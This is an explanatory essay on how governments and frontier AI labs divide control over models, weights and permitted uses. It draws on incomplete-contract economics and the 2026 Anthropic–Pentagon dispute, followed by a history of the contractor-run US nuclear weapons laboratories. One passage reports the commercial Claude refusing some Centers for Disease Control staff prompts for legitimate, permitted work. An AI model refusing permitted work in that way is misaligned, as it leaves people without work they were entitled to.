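# Shared control of frontier AI by governments and companies: contracts, partnerships and compulsion

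## Ownership, control and the decisions that matter

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Most of these companies are private, but governments are increasingly involved in them. Governments buy and test the models, help pay for data centres, take shares, and in some countries can legally compel a company to serve the state ahead of its other customers. A government and a company can therefore share control of the same model. How they divide that control matters mainly when they disagree, and which of them then gets its way often depends on details that both had left vague.

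The United States had such a disagreement in 2026. Its intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Pentagon), gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier's products from covered government systems and contracts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one such designation in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld another, made under a broader statute, by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked for a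 rehearing, and the Clearinghouse litigation database's entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in November.

The department decided what ran on its own systems, and it ordered Claude removed. But it had asked for Claude without the two restrictions, and Anthropic kept them, losing the department as a customer. "Who controls the model?" is therefore too broad a question to answer in this case and has to be split into narrower ones.

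### What a frontier company consists of

The central asset is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training is a very long computation that adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and they are then stored in files. Anyone with a copy and enough compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) can run the model. Weights are an unusual kind of property because they are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. A company can give a government a full working copy and still have its own.

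Besides the weights, a lab depends on staff who know how to train the next model and can resign. Labs often rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and they raise money from investors and lenders, who attach conditions. Customers may not deal with the lab directly. The Department of War, for example, obtained Claude through partner platforms and defence contractors.

Different parties can control each of these, and controlling one does not guarantee control of the others. If a state seized the weights but lost the staff, it would have a working model but no successor to it. A state that owned the data centre but had no right to the weights could evict the company using it, but could do little else.

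### Six decisions

Most of what a state and a lab can fight over falls under six decisions.

- What does the lab train, and when does training stop? This covers the size and purpose of a model, and any pause on safety grounds.
- Who holds the weights? A copy may sit on the company's servers, with a cloud provider or on a government's classified network, and the holder may or may not have the right to modify it. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual-property rights in military AI in August 2025. Within five months, as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts, it was in dispute with Anthropic.
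- What does the lab train the model to refuse? Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Refusals of this kind are in the weights and travel with every copy.
- Who gets access, and when? A lab or a government may hold a model back from the public, from foreign customers or from particular agencies.
- What uses are allowed? Usage policies and contracts settle this, and they bind people rather than software.
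- Who appoints the leaders, and who takes the proceeds?

The Anthropic litigation shows the difference between what a model is trained to refuse and what its users are permitted to do. Only the contract prohibited the two banned uses. The District Court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department and could not directly see what the department did with the model. The prohibition alone therefore could not have stopped those uses. The opposite problem arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the staff's prompts for legitimate work. The work was permitted on paper, but Anthropic and its partners still had to enable the use.

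### Who decides what the contract leaves out

No contract between a state and a lab can cover everything, if only because nobody signing it knows what the models will be able to do two years later. Economists have a well-developed theory of such incomplete contracts. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract names, and residual rights, which are all the rest. In its example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies, the book sells well, and the publisher wants a second run that the contract doesn't cover. The owner of the press decides whether to print it. Residual control is this right to decide whatever the contract or the law leaves open, and Grossman and Hart more or less equate it with owning the asset.

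Their formal model has two firms and two dates. At date 0 the firms sign a contract, and soon afterwards their managers make investments $a_1$ and $a_2$ that pay off mainly within the relationship. At date 1 somebody has to choose the actions $q_1$ and $q_2$ (what to do with each firm's assets), and manager $i$ receives a benefit

$$B_i[a_i, \phi_i(q_1, q_2)],$$

where $\phi_i$ captures how both firms' actions affect firm $i$. The actions are too complicated to describe at date 0, so the owner of firm $i$ gets to choose $q_i$ unless the two sides strike a new bargain. Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining is free and both sides see the same facts. It follows that they always end up with the actions that are best for the two of them jointly. Ownership affects only how they divide the gain and, because they foresee the division, how much each invests at the start.

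Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives a plainer example. A power plant is built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, but the contract does not mention ash, and the mine can demand a high price because the plant has no other supplier. Economists call this hold-up. Buying the mine would solve the problem, but the mine's manager, now an employee, would have less reason to think up improvements because the new owner could veto them or keep the gain.

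Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership more narrowly still, as the power to exclude other people from an asset. In their example, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and will be served on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the 240 three ways and will get only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns it, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. Labs face the chef's problem whenever they build something that only one government wants. Anthropic's "Claude Gov" models, made for national security users, are roughly this kind of investment, and a lab that expected the state to dictate terms afterwards would invest less in them.

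Hart and Moore also point out that an owner can dismiss workers one at a time, while a party to a contract can only "fire" the entire other firm. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since the department could not replace whoever at Anthropic insisted on the restrictions and dropped the company instead. The D.C. Circuit's majority described the Secretary as "making a clean break", in a passage that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reproduces.

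The theory's foundations are less secure than its fame suggests. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational parties could write clever contracts that make ownership unnecessary. Hart knows of no such contract in real life and concludes that the parties are not fully rational, but the original models assume that they are. The theory's more modest claim, that contracts have gaps and somebody fills them, survives this objection.

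### A use that nobody wrote down

Suppose a defence ministry licenses a model for translation and logistics. The contract bans a few uses but has no clause on directing interceptors against incoming missiles, because no model could do that when the two sides signed. A year later a model can, and the ministry wants to go ahead, but the company has doubts.

Suppose the new use is worth 100 to the ministry and would cost the company 30 in risk and staff anger. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can cut the ministry off, so the ministry must pay between 30 and 100 for its consent. If the ministry has a copy on its own machines, out of the company's reach, it can start without paying. The interceptors use the model in both cases, and only the payment differs, as Grossman and Hart would predict.

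Now suppose the company's objection weighs 150. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company refuses every offer the ministry would make, and the use does not happen. If the ministry has its own copy, the company would have to pay it more than 100 to hold back, as in the textbook bargain. Companies do not pay armies for restraint, so the use goes ahead. When one side objects on principle and side payments are out of the question, the power to withhold the model determines what is done with it, as well as who pays. The real dispute looks much closer to this second case. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and the money did not resolve their disagreement.

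In practice, a copy of the weights gives the state control only until the model is out of date, when the lab regains its leverage. At the appeal hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon argued that the company might shut off its model at any moment. The evidence before the District Court contradicted this for a model already delivered. Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed Claude, and no software update could change it. The lab has to train a new model to replace the old one, but the department will want that replacement. The appeals judges gave this point great weight: Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber", in the words Bot Mutiny quotes. The two courts applied different statutes and, on the facts,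 considered different periods.

An any-lawful-use clause lets a government use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy, so it assigns the residual right over uses to the state. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and by February the dispute was about two specific rights it wanted to keep. Hegseth called even those a "veto power". The clause would have settled the interceptor question in the ministry's favour on paper. But if the model's training led it to refuse, the ministry would still need people able to retrain the weights, or a cooperative lab.

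### The right to decide and the ability to

Having the right to decide is of limited use to someone who cannot tell the options apart. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to find out which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

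$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the share of it she can expect from the agent's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is what it costs her to find out.

The agent therefore gets his way with probability $(1-E)e$. As an invented example, if officials understand a proposed training run one time in five and the lab understands it nine times in ten, officials will approve the lab's preferred option 72% of the time. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, among them overload, urgency and having several superiors who must all agree before anyone intervenes. Government oversight of AI would probably face all three.

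A state can try to raise $E$ by testing. The Department of War and its cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Such testing shows how a model behaves on the prompts the testers tried, but leaves much unknown about what training has put into the weights. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the theory, closer supervision also discourages the agent from gathering information, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into it. Where the two sides' aims are far apart, the supervised agent also tells the principal less than an independent agent would.

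In a halfway arrangement, which seems to describe much of government policy, the principal delegates a decision to the agent but can take it back at a cost $c$, as a legislature can impeach a president. She intervenes only when more than $c$ is at stake. If the stakes rise as models become more capable, governments will intervene more even if laws and contracts stay the same. This is one way to reach soft nationalisation, the forecast growth of state control over labs through many separate powers and without a change of owner.

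### From purchase to ownership

The main arrangements run from a plain sale to a state laboratory, in rough order of how much the state owns or formally directs.

| Arrangement | What the state has |
|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Access on the terms any business customer gets |
| Defence contract | Terms of use it has negotiated, perhaps with an any-lawful-use clause |
| Facility clearance | Conditions on the owners, managers and premises of a company that may hold classified information |
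| Control over access | A say in who may use a new model, and when |
| Backing for compute | Conditions attached to loans, guarantees, land or power |
| Defense Production Act | Power to place a rated order, which a US company must put ahead of its other customers' orders |
| Shareholding | Anything from a passive stake to a golden share, a small or special holding with outsized vetoes or board rights |
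| Military-civil fusion | In China, a policy of making civilian technology, firms and talent available to the military, and the reverse |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory | The site and the mission, while an outside body employs the staff and runs the work |
| Outright state ownership | The laboratory, its staff as employees, and the weights |

Ownership is a poor guide to who decides. A compulsory government order can constrain a company much more than a minority shareholder can, even though only the shareholder owns part of the company.

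Owners can lack control for several reasons. Their shares may carry a claim on profits but no votes. Hart and Moore treat control rights and profit rights as separate, though they often go together, so a state could collect dividends from a lab and have no say in what it trains. Owners may also know too little about what they own, as Aghion and Tirole argue of shareholders and boards. Finally, the valuable part of a business may be its people. Hart observes that buying a coal mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, because she can hold out for better terms as an employee just as she did before the sale. A government that nationalised a lab would face the same problem with the researchers who can train the next model, perhaps a few hundred people. The problem shrinks if AI systems take over more of that research, because owning the weights and compute then comes closer to owning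 the whole enterprise.

Control without ownership is just as common. Venture capital contracts often give the investor board control if earnings fall below a set level, and a lender can take charge of the assets after a default. Public funding agreements for data centres could include similar triggers. The same theory also offers an argument for full public ownership. In work on prisons, Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that the case for private provision is weak where the contractor can save money by cutting quality that no contract can specify, such as the quality of the guards, and stronger where innovation matters. Frontier AI has both features to a high degree. Care in safety testing is about as hard to specify as the quality of a prison guard, and almost everything a government wants from a lab depends on the lab continuing to innovate.

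States differ from every other party in these models because they can take assets by force. Grossman and Hart define an owner as having all the rights over an asset that it has not given away or that the government has not "taken by force". That last exception hardly matters between two firms, but when a lab contracts with a state, its customer is also the government that can do the taking. When Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February, he threatened either to ban the company from government work or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. So far as anything restrained the department, it was the courts. The District Court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but struck down the order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

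## The nuclear weapons laboratories: government-owned, contractor-operated

The United States set up its first nuclear weapons laboratory in 1943 and hired a university to run it, and it has used roughly the same arrangement ever since. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The Department of Energy, which inherited the model, has about 14,000 employees, and its contractors have about 100,000, according to the department's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). Those contractors have designed and produced every warhead in the US arsenal.

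The state therefore owns nearly all the kinds of assets that it lacks in a dispute with a private AI lab, including the buildings, the equipment and, in this case, the weapon designs. It has still had to argue for eighty years over who does the work and how, and it has lost some of those arguments.

### Why the state hired contractors

The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The government did not employ the physicists who could design the bomb or the engineers who could make the material for it, so the Corps contracted out this work. The University of California operated Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

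Contractors did not always take the work for profit. DuPont, whose critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, took a fee of one dollar and insisted on leaving when the war ended. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) recounts that Robert Gordon Sproul, president of the University of California, agreed to run Los Alamos without knowing what it was for and once speculated in public that it might be making "a death ray". Sproul meant to pull out at the end of the war, but the Army asked him to stay until Congress had set up a civilian agency. By then the Cold War had started, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence persuaded the university to carry on.

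When Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the bomb programme, it chose to keep using contractors rather than switch to civil servants. The Senate committee behind the law was uneasy about a government monopoly over fissile material and saw contracts as a way to reconcile that monopoly with "our traditional free-enterprise system". Another reason was that contractors could hire and pay people outside civil service rules.

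In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set four principles for dealing with its contractors. The contractor accepts that the Commission is legally responsible for the programme. The Commission accepts that the contractor is an established organisation that knows its business. The Commission gets full access to information and as much control "as the AEC may find necessary". The contractor is to use its own initiative as far as the law allows.

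The clauses on control and initiative can conflict. On a literal reading, the Commission prevails, because it decides how much control is necessary and so holds the residual right to settle whatever the contract leaves open. For about three decades it made little use of that right. Pelfrey calls this the era of "mutuality", when the government chose the programmes, the university had wide freedom in carrying them out, and the two sides settled differences by discussion.

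### Who owns what, and who pays

The modern version is called a management and operating (M&O) contract. Only the Department of Energy uses this form, and the Secretary must personally authorise each contract. Under the original arrangement, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. Since 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act has let universities, non-profits and small firms take title to what they invent under federal contracts, but the department may keep title to inventions from its weapons and naval propulsion programmes.

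The department directs what the laboratory works on, and the contractor may accept work from other customers only if the contract allows it. The contractor is usually a company that exists only to run the one site, with its parent companies guaranteeing its performance. It needs little capital because the Treasury covers its cheques overnight and its budget is normally a line in the department's budget.

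What the contractor earns is a fee on top of these reimbursed costs. Officials must first ask whether a laboratory operator should get any fee at all, and without special approval the answer cannot exceed 75% of what they would pay at a site that isn't a laboratory, such as a weapons factory. They can also pay in time. In the guide's worked example, a contract has a base term of five years and the contractor can earn fifteen more, giving up 1% of its annual fee for each extra year on offer:

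$$15 \text{ years} \times 1\% = 15\%.$$

Under one of the sample clauses, the contract's term starts to lengthen only after two "Outstanding" ratings in a row. An "Excellent" year leaves the term unchanged, and a "Good" one shortens it by a year.

Few companies or universities would run a nuclear weapons laboratory if an accident could bankrupt them, so the government indemnifies its nuclear contractors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. If an accident harms the public, the government pays the claims up to a statutory cap, even if the contractor was at fault. The Department of Energy can fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules and withhold their fees, but these sums are small compared with the damage a bad accident could do. Because the government reimburses their costs and covers their liability, contractors have fewer commercial reasons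 to be careful. Much of the caution has to come from federal rules and inspections, which partly explains why there are so many.

The laboratory receives the rules as "directives", which the contract makes binding. A federal site office at each laboratory administers the contract and oversees safety and security. The site offices at the three weapons laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within the department.

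Many of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), a status that an agency gives to a research centre. People often confuse this status with the M&O contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) explains that such a centre meets a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. It gets unusual access to government information and plans, and must avoid conflicts of interest in return. Sixteen of the department's 17 national laboratories have the status, and other agencies sponsor another 26 centres. The weapons factories have M&O contracts but are not FFRDCs. Although the Congressional Research Service treats FFRDCs as a kind of GOCO, some, such as those at the RAND Corporation, work in the contractor's own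 offices.

### Hiring and firing

The contractor normally chooses the laboratory's director, with the government's approval. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022), its director is also president of the contractor, Triad National Security, which the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research non-profit Battelle own in equal shares. However, the government appointed the first postwar director of Los Alamos without consulting the University of California, which was then the contractor.

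The government has had less success with firing laboratory employees. In 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying for China. The case against him largely collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information. The Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, gave the laboratory's director, John Browne, a list of other employees to fire, including a former director. Richardson could not dismiss them himself because they worked for the university. Browne refused. Richardson then suggested discussing it over breakfast in Santa Fe, where he arrived with television crews and repeated the demand on camera, and Browne refused again. The university's president eventually disciplined three people, with penalties ranging from reprimands to limits on their assignments.

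The department can, however, replace the employer. The latest change at Los Alamos began in October 2017, when NNSA asked for bids. It received four and chose Triad the following June. According to the trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor, the losing bidders had ten days to protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, and NNSA allowed four months for the handover. Triad took over in November 2018. Its contract had a five-year base and five one-year options, at an estimated $2.5 billion a year, according to NNSA (2019). NNSA has since exercised all five options, so the contract runs to October 2028.

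Most of the workforce stays when the contractor leaves, which is partly why the department looks after pensions and labour relations. This continuity is probably the state's biggest advantage under the model. NNSA can drop a contractor and keep almost all the same physicists working, whereas the Pentagon lost the whole company when it broke with Anthropic, including everyone who knew how to build the next Claude.

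### The hydrogen bomb and a second laboratory

The largest decision in the laboratories' history was whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Under the model, the government alone decides what to build. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some physicists, among them Lawrence and Edward Teller, wanted the United States to start a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, potentially a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, unanimously advised against the programme. The five commissioners split, with three opposed. The Defense Department and leading members of Congress's joint atomic energy committee were in favour, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

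So the president made the decision against the advice of most of the commissioners and all the scientists they had formally consulted. But nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would probably not work, and he and Stanislaw Ulam, both at Los Alamos, did not find one that would until early 1951. Several of the earlier opponents, including Oppenheimer, then dropped their resistance. Truman could order the effort, but its success depended on a few people at Los Alamos finding a workable design.

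Teller thought that Los Alamos and its director, Norris Bradbury, were moving too slowly, and he campaigned for a second laboratory. Oppenheimer's committee advised against that as well, and the Commission at first agreed. Teller took his case to the Air Force, the Defense Department and Congress, and in 1952 the Commission gave in. The University of California set up the new laboratory at Livermore as a branch of Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory. According to Pelfrey, the official argument for having two laboratories was that they would compete for the best people and programmes. Los Alamos was the first of the two to test a full-scale hydrogen device, which it did that November, two months after Livermore opened.

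The University of California, the contractor, employed Teller, Lawrence and Bradbury, but as an institution it did little more than agree to run another laboratory. In 1970 a committee of its own faculty called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord" and its management of the laboratories "nominal". The people with influence were individual scientists whom politicians would listen to, whether or not the scientists' employer or director agreed with them.

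### Running a laboratory for no profit, and then for a fee

Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as the engineering branch of Los Alamos. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, did not want to run Sandia, and in 1949 Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take it over. AT&T agreed to do so for no fee and no profit. It may also have wanted goodwill in Washington, because the Justice Department had sued to break up the company a few months before. AT&T ran Sandia until 1993, when it was replaced by Martin Marietta, which later merged into Lockheed Martin.

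Working without a fee gave a contractor considerable independence. The government could not put pressure on it by threatening to cut its fee, and AT&T could have given up Sandia without losing any income. The University of California, which took a modest fixed payment for its costs, saw its position in much the same way. It saw its work as a public service, and in 1991 one of its laboratory administrators wrote that "one does not compete to perform a public service". In 1992 the Department of Energy considered putting the university's contracts out to bid, but it backed down after the university's president, David Gardner, told the Energy Secretary that the university would not compete.

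In return, the 1992 contracts gave the university a larger fee that depended on annual performance scores. Officials had wanted to pay the university more so that they would have more leverage over it. The university proposed the scoring system itself, hoping that officials would then judge results and leave procedures alone. But according to Pelfrey, the department often ignored any evaluation except its own.

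Eleven years later the university's threat to walk away no longer worked. The Lee case had already damaged its standing when two computer drives with classified information went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. They were later found behind a copying machine. Allegations of corrupt purchasing followed in 2002, including a claim that an employee had tried to buy a Ford Mustang with a laboratory card, when in fact a car salesman had defrauded her. Auditors reviewed 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 of fraudulent purchases and $320,000 of costs that the contract might not allow, in a purchasing budget of $120 million. By then Browne had resigned, and the findings did not help the university much. In April 2003 Pete Domenici, the New Mexico senator who had been the university's strongest defender in Congress, endorsed an open competition for the contract, and the department announced one.

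The department required any university bidder to have an industrial partner for the business side, raised the fee to attract private firms, and ruled out negotiation with the bidders. The University of California decided to compete after all, together with Bechtel and two other companies, and won. The company they formed took over Los Alamos in June 2006.

Most of the decisions in this case came from Washington. The department chose to open the contract to competition after Congress had withdrawn its protection, and the university's only real choice was whether to bid. Its faculty backed staying on by three to one in a 2004 poll, although only about a quarter of them supported sharing the management with an industrial partner. The laboratory's science seems to have had little to do with the department's decision. Linton Brooks, the under secretary who reviewed events for the department, found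 that the administrative failures had not affected the science and that the department shared the blame for them.

The change does not appear to have fixed the management. In 2014 a drum of waste, badly packed at Los Alamos, burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and contaminated it. The larger fee did give the government a way to penalize the contractor, and NNSA cut it by about 90% for the year. NNSA later put the contract out to bid again, and Triad won it.

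### Do officials micromanage?

In theory, the government decides what the laboratories do and the contractor decides how. The laboratories have long complained that the government no longer keeps to this division. In the early 1990s the Department of Energy sent "Tiger Teams" to inspect environmental and safety practices. At Berkeley, which does no weapons work, 61 inspectors stayed for five weeks and wrote a 700-page report that found no serious violations. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, the chairman of Motorola, concluded that the GOCO system had become a "virtual GOGO", with the government operating the laboratories as well as owning them.

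Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Congress appointed a panel on the nuclear weapons complex under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. In *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2014), the two chairmen told senators that the viability of the US deterrent was not in doubt, but they criticized how the government ran the complex. Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) quotes Augustine on a culture of mistrust between NNSA and its laboratories, in which officials often overruled the people responsible for getting the work done. The panel's final report that November called many of the complex's practices "inefficient and ineffective" and made 19 recommendations. The National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* repeats that verdict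 on the complex's practices.

A year later, a commission on all 17 national laboratories, known as CRENEL, published its *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015). It counted more than 50 reviews of the laboratories over four decades, with much the same criticisms each time, and found that none had brought comprehensive change. It blamed both the laboratories, which hid things from the department, and the department, which responded with "excessive milestones and budget limitations". That response presumably gave the laboratories more reason to hide things. The commission proposed an annual plan of under ten pages for each laboratory, which would be free to act within that plan as long as it kept officials informed. It also recommended fixed fees instead of performance fees, arguing that freedom from supervision motivates a good laboratory more than money does. Trust varied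 a good deal between sites and had recovered at Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest in the previous decade, so the mistrust does not seem to be inherent in the contract.

The officials reply that the contractors spend a great deal of public money, often badly. GAO has reported on inadequate oversight of these contractors for more than 30 years, which is nearly the opposite of the laboratories' complaint. In July 2026 GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* listed 80 construction and equipment projects at laboratories and weapons plants, each costing over $50 million and together as much as $65.5 billion. The top estimate for one of them, a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, was $10.65 billion in 2021, but NNSA now thinks it could cost $25 billion. A uranium plant at another site ran far over budget, and NNSA itself concluded that officials noticed so late partly because of poor oversight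 of the contractor and unreliable data.

Both complaints can be true. Sixty-one inspectors can spend five weeks on safety paperwork at one laboratory while nobody at headquarters knows what a plant at another site will cost. GAO's findings suggest that the kind of supervision matters more than the amount. NNSA's management of contractors and projects has been on GAO's list of high-risk programmes for two decades. The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten laboratories through the same type of contract, came off the list in 2009 after its project management improved. GAO had credited frequent reviews by independent experts, which caught problems before they became expensive.

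The current administration has mostly sided with the laboratories. According to Fox News, their leaders told the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, that a building can cost them 60% more than it costs a business across the street. In March 2025 Wright told the department to raise the limit on projects that more junior decision-makers can approve from $50 million to $300 million, and to cut back on independent reviews. In August 2026 the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in Berkeley Lab's contract, according to the lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

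Two parts of the same department then disagreed about whether contractors may approve projects. The Office of Science gave laboratory directors the power to approve each stage of 20 projects at nine laboratories. Its officials argued that the directors were already reviewing the same documents. But a laboratory director is the contractor's employee, so the contractor's own staff now approve its projects. NNSA's lawyers advised that this power is inherently governmental, so no contractor may hold it, and NNSA has delegated none of its 13 projects of that size. GAO pointed out that the department had set no goals for judging whether the change was working. Wright's memorandum would make peer reviews optional, including those that had helped the Office of Science.

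### Do the laboratories steer the government?

The opposite complaint is that the laboratories know so much more than their sponsors that they end up choosing the policy. Federal rules bar M&O contractors from determining basic government policy, but the department's formal authority gives it little real control if it lacks the expertise to oversee the laboratories. Glauthier and colleagues found laboratories keeping quiet about their contacts with Congress and acting "below the radar" to start new programmes. They also found that the department gave its own staff too little technical training, that few headquarters officials had spent time in the field, and that critical audits had discouraged it from borrowing laboratory experts.

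The best evidence about the laboratories' influence on weapons policy concerns nuclear testing. In 1978, while President Carter was negotiating a complete ban on tests, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, told him at the White House that without tests they could not vouch for the weapons in the long run. Carter never secured the treaty, and Agnew later took credit for changing his mind. Agnew probably overstated his influence, because the military chiefs also opposed a ban and relations with Moscow collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Still, Carter had no means of checking the directors' technical claim himself, and both were contractor employees whose laboratories had a large stake in the answer.

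But the laboratories have also lost on the question of testing. Congress stopped US tests in 1992, although the laboratories' directors had argued for decades that they needed them. When President Clinton later sought a permanent ban, the directors accepted it on the understanding that they would get a large programme of computer simulation and experiments to maintain the stockpile without explosions. Critics say the government funded this programme to win their consent. That may be true, but the president still got a policy that the laboratories had long resisted. It was the Senate that rejected the test ban treaty, in 1999.

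University of California presidents defended the contracts partly on the principle that a university could protect scientists who gave Washington unwelcome advice. A government that wants honest warnings about its weapons has to tolerate experts who sometimes argue for their own programmes, because it would be hard to write a rule that stopped such advocacy without also stopping the warnings. Congress has favoured independence by requiring the directors of the three weapons laboratories to write an assessment of the stockpile each year, which the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass to the president unchanged.

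Officials who can't judge an expert's claim can best check it by asking another expert. A few weeks after Agnew and Batzel met with President Carter, three veterans of weapons design, including Bradbury, who had retired, wrote to the president that the stockpile could stay reliable without tests. Having two design laboratories also gives officials a second opinion. They can ask Livermore about a claim from Los Alamos, because Livermore has the knowledge to judge it and, as a rival for funds, a motive to find fault. This works less well when both laboratories want the same thing, as they did in 1978.

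## A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory for AI

The United States has no government-owned laboratory that trains frontier AI. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. President Trump set it up by executive order in November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the text of that order, compares the programme to the Manhattan Project.

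Under the order, the Energy Secretary runs a shared platform of supercomputers, cloud services, scientific data and models. The Secretary also draws up a list of problems to work on, which the president's science adviser reviews and expands. Trump left the Secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets for what the department and its partner companies make together, including inventions from experiments directed by AI.

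So far the mission is mostly a way of funding research. Federal commitments had passed $5 billion by July 2026, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). By October there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The official goals include faster weapons design. The Pentagon is on track to commit over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners outside government have promised more than $800 million in cash, computing credits, access to models and other help. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) says that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research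 money to it.

### What the companies and the laboratories each hold

Contractors such as Triad run the national laboratories, and the AI companies come in as suppliers. Their terms vary a good deal.

| Arrangement | Hardware | Weights | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The government's Venado supercomputer | OpenAI's, with a working copy on Venado | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories |
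| Lux at Oak Ridge | Companies supply and pay for it, on a government site | Whoever trains or installs a model | Each side, for its share of the machine |
| Solstice at Argonne | A partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, probably on similar terms | Whoever trains or installs a model | Probably each side, for its share |
| Nuclear safeguards for Claude | A top secret system for tests, commercial servers for the public service | Anthropic | NNSA's specialists, with Anthropic |
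| Reflection AI's models | The department's | The department gets models it can modify | The department's researchers |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee AI arranges it | Anyone, after release | Laboratory scientists |

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado with Microsoft's help. By August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory was running o3 there on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI presumably cannot monitor the work on that network or switch the model off, so the laboratory now controls how the model is used day to day, although it did not get the means to make the next model.

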